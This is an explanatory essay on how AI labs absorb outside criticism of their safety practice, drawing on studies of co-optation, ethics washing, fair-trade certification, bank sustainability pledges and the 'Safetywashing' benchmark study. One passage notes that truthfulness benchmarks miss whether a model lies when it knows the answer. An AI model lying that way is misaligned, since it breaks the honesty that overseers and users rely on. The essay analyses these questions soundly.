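# How AI labs absorb outside criticism of their safety practice, and what survives

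## Labs, their outside critics, and how to tell a change of conduct from a change of words

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since the mid-2010s, outsiders have pressed such companies to remove bias from their products, disclose more about their models, let others test them, and slow down. The labs have taken up many of these demands in some form. They publish reports on where their models fail, give outside testers access, and employ people to work on ethics and safety. Recently, some have also taken up the call for restraint. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits.

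It is much less clear how outside criticism changes what the labs do. Adoption means that a lab takes up a demand in any form, whether as a word, a document, an office or a change to a product. Conduct means only what the lab does with its models, releases, staff or spending. A lab can adopt a great deal while changing its conduct very little, and people disagree about how often this happens and why. Some think adoption disarms critics by giving them recognition instead of what they asked for. Others think a lab's public promises give critics leverage that grows with time. Still others expect adoption to last only where outsiders can check on the lab and punish it.

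### The critics and their demands

An outside critic is a person or body that demands a change in a lab's practice while not under the lab's direction. Academic auditors are the most methodical. They test a product, often without asking the company, and publish the results. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses gender from photographs of faces. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits the study with pressuring the companies to act. Ordinary users sometimes do the same work informally. In 2020, people on Twitter noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool often favoured white faces over Black ones.

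Civil-society groups campaign, lobby and rate the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also issues a regular scorecard of AI companies' safety practices. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models for dangerous abilities, usually with the lab's cooperation. Safety campaigners, who fear that advanced AI could escape human control, range from well-funded researchers to Guido Reichstadter, who went on a 30-day hunger strike against Anthropic in 2025.

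Former staff bring inside knowledge to outside criticism. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a former policy chief of OpenAI had founded an institute to press for independent safety audits. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) covered his departure alongside similar alarms from AI executives.

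Political figures on the left and right have joined the critics. Sanders (2026), the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, quoting the companies' past pledges to stop under certain conditions and telling them to pause. More than 60 allies of President Trump, including Steve Bannon, asked him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

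These critics do not all want the same thing, even when they use the same word, such as "bias". The face-recognition auditors objected to software that erred more often on some groups than on others. Trump's July 2025 order is also about bias, but according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), it tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A change that satisfies one critic may do nothing for the other, or may offend them.

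Critics who demand openness want labs to disclose how they tested a model, what it does badly, and what protection they give whistleblowers. Demands about evaluation concern who does the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives two reasons not to leave testing to the labs: they cannot foresee all the outside risks of their own systems, and they have the wrong incentives. Demands about pace are the hardest to meet because a company would have to delay or give up what it sells.

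Whether a demand succeeds seems to depend a good deal on how hard it is to meet. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of those who build or use AI. When the harm was clear and an easy alternative was available, the dispute could end within a year. Stanford dropped an algorithm for allocating COVID-19 vaccines within days of its doctors' protests. The 2023 pause letter drew thousands of signatures and wide publicity. It prompted discussion of regulation and safety audits, but no pause followed. Most of the targets in the study were governments, police forces and ordinary companies, so its findings apply only loosely to AI labs.

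### What the labs set up

A lab program is an ongoing effort, with a name and usually some staff, through which a lab takes up a demand. There are four common kinds.

- Model documentation is a report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. The long system cards that labs now publish with their models descend from the shorter "model cards" that Google researchers proposed in 2019.
- A safety framework is a lab's published policy naming dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and what the lab will do if a model has them.
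- Evaluator access lets an outside body test a model. In its strongest form an embedded evaluator works inside the lab with access much like an employee's.
- An ethics office is a team, board or officer with the task of advising on a product's effects on society.

Ethics programs spread early among technology companies. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) lists ethics teams or advisory boards at Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind. It also notes that the oversight boards at companies such as Google had no independent authority to veto a project, so readers can learn little about a program's powers from its name.

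### Outside, as of when?

The line between a lab and its critics has moved. Concern about the safety of advanced AI began largely among people outside the industry who had little standing in universities either. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago to work on the problem, and until quite recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe", as the AI researcher David Krueger put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an earlier time when people took the field for science fiction or pseudoscience.

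The subject quickly became respectable after that. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and another at Asilomar, California, in 2017 brought it to AI researchers at large, and several thousand of them signed the principles from the second, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 partly to reduce the threat AI might pose to human existence. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause over a decade, creating what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a pipeline of talent into the labs as well as into universities, think tanks and government. AI companies came to have departments working on what had been a complaint about them.

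AI ethics, by contrast, grew out of an older tradition of research on how algorithms affect society, and gained force when products already in use began to do visible harm, as *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts. The two camps have often disagreed, so a lab that hires from one has not necessarily listened to the other.

People also keep crossing the line between labs and their outside critics. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. In July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An engineer who signs such a statement on their own account comes close to being an outside critic, but an executive who could change the company's plans does not. Whether someone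 counts as outside therefore depends on their position when they made the demand.

### Five questions for every case

Since critics, demands and programs vary so much, it helps to put the same questions to each case.

1. Who demanded what?
2. What did the lab adopt?
3. What changed in its conduct, as measured by someone other than the lab?
4. Which part of the demand did the lab drop?
5. Who can now punish a reversal?

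The wording of the original demand matters because later accounts tend to simplify it. Asking labs to stop is different from asking for rules that slow every lab at once, and a company may sincerely support the second while refusing the first. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite its chief executive's calls for a slowdown. That is a poor result for anyone who hoped the company would slow down alone, but it doesn't refute a call for common rules.

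Most cases run short of evidence when it comes to measurement. Even an outside measurement may rest on what the company chose to publish. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 scorecard, relying largely on public policies, research and disclosures, together with a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. A lab could presumably raise some of its grades just by publishing more. But the reviewers did look past the documents in places, concluding in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation.

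Those who might punish a lab include regulators, courts, customers, investors and staff who might leave. A formal power to punish may have little effect. Pi and colleagues recount that European authorities fined Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company, a total of €95.7 million, and that it has largely avoided paying because it has no establishment or assets in the EU. The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models before release is voluntary, as the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) notes, so a lab could stop taking part without breaking any rule.

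### A worked example

Suppose a lab called Larkfield sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A university group asks it 1,000 questions in each of three languages. The chatbot gets 30 wrong in English, 120 in Portuguese and 140 in Swahili. The group demands that Larkfield make the chatbot as accurate in the other languages as it is in English, publish error rates for every language, and withdraw the product in any language where it gets more than 50 questions in 1,000 wrong.

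The newspapers report only the Portuguese figure. Larkfield adopts three measures. It announces a language-fairness program, hires a team of four, and adds a section to its system card with error rates for English and Portuguese. A year later a second university writes 1,000 new questions of the same kind, so that Larkfield cannot have trained the chatbot on them, and finds 30 errors in English, 40 in Portuguese and 140 in Swahili. Larkfield's conduct has therefore changed for Portuguese, where it cut errors by two-thirds, but not for Swahili.

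The dropped parts are the withdrawal rule and the Swahili figures. The two are connected, since a published Swahili error rate would show that the product makes nearly three times as many errors as the rule allows. The answer to the fifth question also differs by language. A hospital chain in Brazil has written the Portuguese error rate into its contract and can stop paying if the rate goes up. Swahili speakers have no comparable protection, and Larkfield could dissolve its new team at any time and face only some bad press.

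A general upgrade of the model would probably have helped in Swahili too, so Larkfield seems to have worked on Portuguese specifically. The audit may have prompted that work, but the hospital chain wanted the same improvement. If the chain was already negotiating before the audit came out, Larkfield may have done the work for its customer.

### Why critics' influence is hard to show

Real cases have the same problem, usually with more possible causes. The lab may have already planned the change. In September 2026, during a week of public alarm about AI, news came that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN account that the talks had begun earlier, prompted by a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. So the September critics did not start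 the talks, although the timing made it look that way. Earlier critics might have done so by influencing Hassabis, since the case for third-party audits was in print by January and Trump's allies had asked for mandatory testing in May, but the dates alone don't establish that influence.

Incidents are another rival cause, and they tend to strengthen the critics while also frightening the company. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that companies were starting to take its scorecards more seriously, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. Tegmark has an obvious interest in that explanation, but he also said that teenage suicides linked to chatbots and major cyberattacks had raised the stakes. Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in late 2025. By then it faced lawsuits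 from bereaved families, an investigation by the Texas attorney general and heavy press attention. It acted before any of the families' suits was resolved, and outsiders cannot tell which pressure led it to act.

Customers and laws can also explain why a lab changes its conduct. A lab that adjusts its model's political answers after Trump's order may be responding to the government as a critic or as a customer. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers observed that labs were publishing and updating safety frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached, so the deadlines explain the changes at least as well as criticism does. But critics can also help bring about a law. Survivors of deepfake harassment campaigned for years for what became the US Take It Down Act, so a company that now obeys it is responding to them indirectly.

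Labs also have their own motives. When Anthropic and OpenAI warned about AI safety in September 2026, the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, carried by Global News, 2026). Outsiders can rarely settle that, because the evidence is in internal plans and messages. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from public sources and could not see measures that companies took internally, so their account leaves out quiet concessions and plans that were under way before anyone complained.

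Cases are more persuasive when a company gave up something valuable soon after a specific demand. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Within about three months of the first press reports, Google said it would not renew the contract, although the work might have led to far larger defence deals. Three years later Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government whose terms bar them from halting service under boycott pressure. Hundreds of workers protested, but the companies kept the contract. Staff protest can therefore hardly be the whole explanation for Google's decision on Maven, since the company was also free to let that contract lapse.

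## The view that adoption disarms the critics

When Google let the Maven contract lapse, the protesters clearly got what they had asked for. Disputes usually end less clearly. The company agrees with its critics, and people then argue about how much its agreement means. On the most pessimistic view, the company defeats its critics by agreeing with them. It adopts their language, perhaps hires a few of them, and the pressure fades before it has to make any major sacrifice.

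### Co-optation, from dams to drinks coolers

The idea comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and make fertiliser in a poor part of the American South. The agency's leaders promised to work through local institutions. Selznick did his research during the Second World War, and in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence.

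Selznick found two versions of this at the TVA. The agency set up local farmers' associations that helped run its programmes but had little say over them. He called this formal co-optation, because the outsiders shared the work and the responsibility but not the power. The agency also handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the better-off farmers and their lobby, the Farm Bureau. Selznick called this informal co-optation. It gave the TVA powerful protectors, but they steered its farm policy towards their own interests, even against other New Deal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers.

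In the original case, co-optation changed the organisation too, at least where the outsiders had power of their own. Later writers mostly use the term for the formal kind. Green, for instance, describes co-optation as an institution adopting parts of its critics' case without meaningfully acting on their demands or letting them make decisions. *Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA's early years, re-examines Selznick's account in *TVA and the Grass Roots* and puts open conflict among New Deal factions at the centre, which would make absorption only part of the explanation.

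Another sociologist, William Gamson, made the idea measurable. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American protest groups and asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for its cause, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. These two yes-or-no questions give four possible outcomes.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
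|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents do not accept the group** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

A co-opted group gets recognition but nothing else. This would happen to a critic who sat on a lab's advisory board but never changed a decision. In pre-emption, the opponents grant the benefit the group sought but still refuse to deal with it. A lab would pre-empt an auditor by fixing a fault the auditor found without ever acknowledging the auditor.

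Gamson's results give the pessimists little support. Only about one group in ten was co-opted, and most of the groups that won acceptance also won new advantages. But his grid has no category for a demand that the target grants in part, which is how companies usually respond.

In a study of Greenpeace's campaign against Coca-Cola, Alexa Trumpy addresses those partial cases by distinguishing three results that can look alike when announced. In reform, the company makes the change the campaigners wanted. In compromise, both sides make concessions. In co-optation, the campaigners adopt the company's goals while the company changes little.

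Greenpeace campaigned for Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate, in its coolers and vending machines. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the company agreed in June 2000 to begin phasing them out, spend more on research into alternatives, and require HFC-free refrigeration in all new equipment by the 2004 Athens Olympics. It evidently missed that date, because in December 2009 it promised in a joint press release with Greenpeace (2009) that all new coolers and vending machines would be HFC-free by 2015. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reported that Coca-Cola had put more than 1.8 million HFC-free machines into service by October 2016.

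In 2005 an observer could fairly have called this co-optation, because Greenpeace had recently shared a conference platform with Coca-Cola, Unilever and McDonald's, and the company was behind on its promise. By 2016 it looked more like reform, or like a compromise in which Greenpeace accepted a delay of about a decade. The agreement did not disarm Greenpeace, which kept pressing for a full phase-out after the first concession.

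### How a standard weakens

Fair-trade coffee is better evidence for the pessimists. The fair-trade movement set out to pay small farmers in poor countries more than the world market did. Roasters who used its label had to buy from democratic cooperatives of these farmers at or above a guaranteed minimum price, and pay a premium for community projects. A certifier independent of the roasters checked that they did. Jaffee (2012) used documents, press coverage and interviews with a range of people in fair trade to examine what happened when very large companies joined.

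Starbucks joined fair trade in 2000, under threat of protests at its cafés. Fair-trade beans then made up less than 1% of its supply. The US certifier accepted that, so Starbucks could display the same label as a small roaster that bought all its coffee on fair-trade terms. Nestlé later obtained the label for a product that was a tiny share of its coffee business. Some of the small roasters who had built the market gave up the label in protest.

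The large buyers did increase their purchases. By 2009 more than 10% of Starbucks's coffee was fair trade, a large quantity for a company of its size. The certifier earned a fee on each pound sold under the label, so as sales grew, its budget came to depend on the companies that sold the most, and those companies wanted a large supply that was easy to manage. In 2011 the certifier, by then called Fair Trade USA, broke with the international fair-trade body and set out to certify coffee from large plantations. Under the international rules, only small farmers' cooperatives had qualified.

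The certifier first let one big customer start small, which was a reasonable way to bring it in. Big customers then gained influence over the certifier because of the volume they bought, and the certifier later changed the rule about who counted as a fair-trade farmer. No one abolished the standard, and the label looked much the same to shoppers throughout. Jaffee concludes that when a movement works mainly through certification, companies co-opt it by weakening or diluting the standard.

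A standard can weaken even while its wording stays the same. The guaranteed minimum price for coffee barely changed in dollars between the late 1980s and 2007, so inflation steadily reduced its value to farmers. In AI, some critics see a similar dilution when companies call a model "open source" after releasing only its weights, the trained parameters.

The farmers might not have been better off with the strict standard. Suppose a strict label brings farmers an extra 30 cents a pound and roasters sell 1 million pounds under it, so the farmers gain $300,000. If a weaker label brings them only 10 cents a pound but the big companies sell 10 million pounds under it, the farmers gain $1 million, even if the strict label disappears. At these rates, the weaker label brings farmers more money once it sells more than three times as much coffee. Fair Trade USA could also say that plantation labourers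 are often poorer than farmers who own land, and that the old rules left them out. Someone who thinks fair trade exists to raise incomes should take these arguments seriously, but for someone who thinks it exists to give small farmers control over their own trade, the extra sales don't make up for the change.

The arithmetic also works only if the benefits add up. A farmer who gets 10 cents instead of 30 is still 10 cents better off, but many demands on AI labs bring little or no benefit if they are only partly met. If a test for a dangerous ability is too weak to detect it, ten labs running the test are no safer than one. A rule against releasing a dangerous model does little good if it has an exception for when a rival is about to release one. So the defence of weaker standards works better for demands such as lowering error rates, where half the improvement is worth roughly half as much,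 than for demands that a lab stop at a set limit.

### Ethics washing

Critics of the technology industry began making the same argument about ethics in the late 2010s. "Ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using the language of ethics to look responsible and keep regulators away, without changing much. Ben Wagner and several other writers used the term in 2018 and 2019. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) describes how companies had used "ethics" to promote deregulation and self-regulation.

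One of the best-known accusations came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the 52-person group that the European Commission appointed to draw up ethics guidelines for AI. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that should be off limits. As Green recounts, Metzinger complained that industry representatives watered these down, and he called the resulting guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague. His account is that of someone who lost the argument, but the group's makeup supports him on who dominated it, since only four members were ethicists. The industry's success was only partial, because the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans several uses outright, including some forms of social scoring.

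Green's own account doesn't assume that anyone is cynical. Ethics staff in a company have to persuade product teams to cooperate, and the teams can usually ignore them. Green relies heavily on an ethnography of Silicon Valley by Metcalf, Moss and boyd, which found that these staff therefore look for things the company is not yet doing but could do. Those include adopting a checklist or a fairness toolkit, but not dropping a profitable product. Sincere people can make such choices for years and produce many reforms without changing the business that caused the trouble. Green calls this the absorption of ethics into corporate logic.

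Green also borrows an explanation of why some movements are easier for companies to absorb than others. A movement is easier to absorb if it has factions, because a company can fund the ones willing to work with it and so make them more influential. It is also easier to absorb if the problem seems to have a technical fix that someone can sell. Criticism of AI has both features. For example, a company can respond to a complaint about biased software by improving the software, without addressing whether police should have it at all.

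One of Green's examples turned out differently from his account. Microsoft had promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms, and then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company accused of supporting military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft said that AnyVision complied with its principles. Green takes this to show either that the principles were flexible enough to permit anything or that Microsoft followed them only when convenient. In March 2020, however, Microsoft announced that it would sell its stake and stop making minority investments in facial-recognition companies. An investigation it commissioned had not found that AnyVision's technology powered a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank, so Microsoft could have kept the shares and said it had been cleared. Selling the stake was a change of conduct, although the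 stake was small for a company of Microsoft's size.

A different line of criticism treats ethics as useful to the companies in itself. Steinhoff (2023), in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, accepts that AI ethics is ethics washing but gives two reasons why this explanation is incomplete. Much of the work comes from universities, nonprofits and small groups, some of them hostile to the big companies. Research on greenwashing also suggests that audiences are not easily fooled. If ethics washing convinces few people, the companies must have some other reason to fund it.

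Steinhoff argues that large technology companies get cheap research by using funding and jobs to influence which problems outside researchers work on. The companies then take whatever methods and tools improve their products or calm objections to them without interfering with the data collection they depend on. Steinhoff calls this network of researchers "subordinated" because the outsiders do the work but don't set the agenda and rarely own the results. Up to 2019, for example, Google had published 6,447 papers, with 3,397 outside organisations as co-authors, but it shared ownership of only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications.

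Those figures cover all of Google's research, however, and are little guide to ethics research, much of which anyone may use, including critics. Steinhoff describes the paper as theoretical and in need of empirical follow-up. Its main premise is also open to doubt. The premise is that ethics and profit conflict irreconcilably, because firms that spend money on anything but profit lose out to competitors. Yet the paper also treats these firms as monopolies of knowledge, and monopolies can best afford to do something unprofitable.

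The surviving part of the theory is testable. It predicts that a company will adopt the parts of a demand that fit its business and drop the rest, whatever the merits of each. The invented lab in the previous section did this when it reduced errors in the language for which it had a paying customer.

### Whose word is "safety"?

The most recent form of the charge comes from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, in which Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They mean that these groups take established terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case", and give them looser meanings. Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military use, and fear that the looser terms will help unreliable systems get into weapons and critical infrastructure.

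In engineering, safety means preventing a system from endangering its surroundings. Engineers must show that a system, in a particular use, stays below a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. Khlaaf and West trace this practice to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. He also thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, while the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

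Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety but dropped the threshold for acceptable risk. A safety case was originally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If nobody outside the company has decided what counts as acceptable, and the product is a general-purpose model with no stated use, a document called a safety case can't show this. The company then decides how much risk is acceptable as well as measuring it. They add that people in AI often conflate "safety" with alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend, or with how capable the model is.

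Khlaaf and West are right that the difference matters. A reader who knows what a safety case means for a nuclear plant might assume that a lab's safety case meets a comparable standard. But the word "co-option" suggests that the labs took "safety" from engineers who were pressing them for it. They took it largely from people outside the industry who, as the previous section described, were already using it for their fear of losing control of advanced AI. Khlaaf and West think many of those people misuse the word too. So when a lab hires safety researchers and tests its models for the dangers they worry about, one set of critics may see its demand being met while another sees the word moving further from its proper meaning.

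There is also a practical objection to demanding a single safety figure. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because they have watched many pumps, but nobody has comparable records of the ways a new model might fail, or a full list of what people will use it for. Khlaaf and West would reply that such models should therefore be kept out of critical systems until someone specifies a use and tests for it. The objection is thus a reason not to demand a single figure for a general-purpose model, but it hardly applies to a model that helps choose military targets.

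*Safetywashing* (2024), a study by AI safety researchers themselves, supports part of the complaint. It tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure anything separate from general ability. The researchers compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both. A lab could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher "safety" score and announce progress on safety when it had only made the model more capable, which the study calls "safetywashing".

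A truthfulness test might consist of questions that people often get wrong. A model that has learned more facts will score higher on it, but the score doesn't measure whether the model will lie when it knows the answer, which is what people mostly worry about when they ask for honest AI. A lab could therefore fully meet the demand for a truthfulness score without learning anything about that danger.

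The correlation has limits as evidence, though. A chatbot that knows more about drug interactions is safer for someone asking about them, so a safety measure can track ability and still measure something that matters. The labs that train the largest models also tend to have the largest safety teams, which would raise both sets of scores together even if the safety work were effective. The researchers found that safetywashing was possible, but this doesn't show that labs had deliberately passed off general progress as safety progress. They propose defining safety research by goals that general progress does not achieve by itself. That would make safetywashing harder, but it might also exclude real safety gains that come with greater ability.

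### Could anything count against it?

The main danger of the pessimistic view is that it can interpret any response from a lab as a failure. On this view, a lab that rejects a demand is resisting, one that publishes principles is ethics washing, and one that fixes its product has found a technical fix that distracts from the larger question. Someone who reasons this way will never recognize real success, and so cannot tell labs that reform from labs that pretend to.

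The view is worth testing only if evidence could prove it wrong. Critics could write down the expensive part of their demand, and the date by which they expect it, before the lab responds. If the lab then grants that part on time, the view is wrong about that case. Coca-Cola is hard to classify under this test because it went a long way towards replacing the refrigerants, which was the expensive part, but did so years after the date it had first agreed to.

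The claim that adoption *disarms* critics needs a further kind of evidence, because critics may lose interest for many other reasons, such as a new scandal elsewhere or a shortage of money. To show that a company's adoption quieted them, one would have to compare it with a similar company that refused and see whether the pressure on the first fell faster. Green and Steinhoff offer no such comparison. The closest evidence in Steinhoff's paper is a survey of 211 software companies, which found that ethics guidelines had no notable impact on practice. That finding doesn't show whether the guidelines calmed critics.

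Some critics kept objecting. When the industry took up "AI ethics", the sociologist Ruha Benjamin pointed out that many people working on the harms of technology don't describe their work as "ethical AI". A company that adopts the label gains little influence over people who never used it. Fair trade was more vulnerable because the label was the movement's main tool and the certifier was paid by the companies it was supposed to check. The pessimists' case is therefore strongest when critics depend on the company for money or access, or have put most of their effort into a word that the company can also use.

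Bietti worries that critics who recognise ethics washing may then dismiss ethics itself as a trick, a reaction Bietti calls "ethics bashing". These critics treat moral philosophy as a public-relations device, an ivory-tower exercise or a rival to political organising. They mistake ethics for the boards and principles that companies set up in its name. For Bietti, moral philosophy is a way of questioning any arrangement, including the choice to let companies regulate themselves. Critics who say a lab dropped the part of a demand that mattered also need moral philosophy to explain why it mattered.

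## The view that adopted words come to bind the firm

A company that takes up its critics' language also gives them something to quote. Once a lab has publicly promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, critics only have to show that it skipped a test, without first persuading it that such tests matter. People who find this encouraging can accept much of what the pessimists say about companies' motives. They expect many promises to be empty at first, but they think a company will find it hard to repeat a promise for years without starting to keep it.

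### Aspirational talk

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, argues that a gap between a company's words and its actions is not necessarily bad. "Aspirational talk" here means statements in which an organisation describes itself by ideals it does not yet meet. Companies are often told to claim only what they already do. A company that followed this advice would avoid hypocrisy, but critics could hold it to nothing better than its current practice.

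*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), by the same authors, describes when such talk is likely to lead to action. It helps if someone with authority states the ideal publicly and fairly precisely. Employees then want their workplace to live up to it, while customers and campaigners notice the gap between the ideal and what the company does, and use the company's own words to demand change. Lisa Koep heard something similar from the people who write these statements when she interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the US. According to Emerald Publishing, one executive called the statements a "commitment device", something people use to make it harder to back out later.

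Aspirational talk can also fail. Managers often keep an ideal vague so that they can later deny having broken it. Audiences who hear too many grand promises may stop expecting any of them to matter, which Christensen and colleagues call aspirational inflation. Critics may also use a firm's words against it without changing what it does. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" drew spoofs and more pressure to phase out fossil fuels, but BP is still an oil company. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that when managers keep repeating an ideal that practice contradicts, staff first pay attention and then disengage.

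### How a hollow policy can become a real one

The best-known account of the process comes from banking. In the early 2000s, environmental groups campaigned against Citigroup, ABN AMRO and other banks over loans for logging, palm oil and fossil-fuel projects. In June 2003, ten banks launched the Equator Principles, voluntary rules for managing the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams and mines. One campaigner complained that a bank could join by issuing little more than a press release. By May 2012, 77 institutions had joined.

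Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, interviewed 34 people, including bankers and campaigners, and analysed more than 750 documents. Their account of how an empty promise gains substance goes roughly like this:

1. A bank signs up to protect its reputation.
2. It needs people to apply the rules, so it hires specialists or gives existing staff the job.
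3. These people take the rules seriously. They carry campaigners' demands into the bank, and gain influence there as the work grows.
4. Managers promise improvements in public. Going back on them, or defending the gap between promise and practice, becomes embarrassing.

Several interviewees compared the principles to a Trojan horse that brought committed environmentalists into the banks. Haack and colleagues call the last step "moral entrapment". Some banks that had not signed said they feared the principles "may get out of control", so they evidently did not think signing was an empty gesture.

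The documents partly fit this account. Until about 2006, banks mostly talked about how many institutions had joined. After that they talked more about training, reporting and putting the rules into practice, which campaigners had been demanding all along. But Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any bank changed its practice. One campaigner told them that banks typically resisted a demand for years and then offered a much weaker version of it, such as a working group.

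The negative share of coverage in the general and trade press also fell, from 65% in 2004 to 31% in 2010. This could have happened because the banks were keeping their promises better, or because the promises alone had placated their critics.

### A model of hollow promises

Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn (2021) formalized the idea in *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility*. In their model, a firm can ignore a practice, adopt it ceremonially (sign up without doing the work), or adopt it substantively. At each step the firm may move from one state to another, with probabilities that depend on whether outsiders can see what firms are really doing. Under certain conditions, substantive adoption in the model is most common when firms can hide at first and outsiders can check on them later.

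Suppose there are 100 banks. If outsiders can check from the start, only ten banks sign, and all ten do the work. If nobody can check at first, 80 sign and do nothing. Once outsiders gain access, each of the 80 has to do the work or leave. If half of them do the work, 40 banks end up with a real policy instead of ten. Delaying the checks leads to more real policies as long as more than one signer in eight does the work. But if leaving is easy and 75 of them go, only five banks have a real policy, and checking from the start would have been better.

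An earlier version of the model, in Haack and Schoeneborn's *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility*, assumes that few firms go straight from doing nothing to doing the work, and that firms doing the work under scrutiny rarely stop. The 2021 version adds the condition that abandoning a practice must be difficult, and it excludes firms that sign out of opportunism. Haack and Schoeneborn say that the probabilities still need empirical support. They infer that retreat is hard partly from the moral entrapment they had described at the banks, so the model can't serve as independent evidence of that entrapment.

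The model must also include something that ends the period of hiding. The University of Lausanne (2016) explains that firms doing the work have a reason to end it themselves. As long as nobody can check, they look no better than firms that only pretend to do it, so they push for disclosure across the industry.

On this account, critics should go easy on hollow promises in the early years, which is odd advice if promises work because critics quote them. The campaigners in the banking case instead founded a network to monitor the banks in 2004, the year after the principles began. If critics wait, a bank may also finance several harmful dams before anyone checks its policy. For a lab whose tests are meant to catch a dangerous model before release, even a short period of hollow testing could be too long.

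### What happened at 300 large firms

McDonnell, King and Soule's *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015) offers much better evidence that small concessions lead to larger ones. They followed 300 large US firms from 1993 to 2009 and recorded boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues. They also recorded when a firm first published a social responsibility report or made a board committee responsible for such issues. Firms that faced more challenges were more likely to take one of these steps.

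To find out what happened next, McDonnell and colleagues compared 121 cases of adoption with 121 similar firms that had not taken the same step. They measured each firm's receptiveness by how it treated shareholder proposals. A firm could agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the regulator for permission to exclude it. The score runs from −1, for a firm that tried to exclude every proposal, to 1, for a firm that agreed to them all.

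From the year before adoption to the year after, adopters' scores rose by about 0.23 relative to the others. For a firm with four proposals, that is roughly the difference between letting all four go to a vote and agreeing to two. A similar gap remained four years later, and no firm in the sample dropped its committee or report.

But nearly two-thirds of the gap arose because the comparison firms became less receptive. The adopters' own scores rose by less than 0.1, other things being equal. The committees and reports may therefore have done more to keep firms from becoming less receptive to activists than to make them more receptive. That would still help the activists, though the effect is smaller than the gap suggests.

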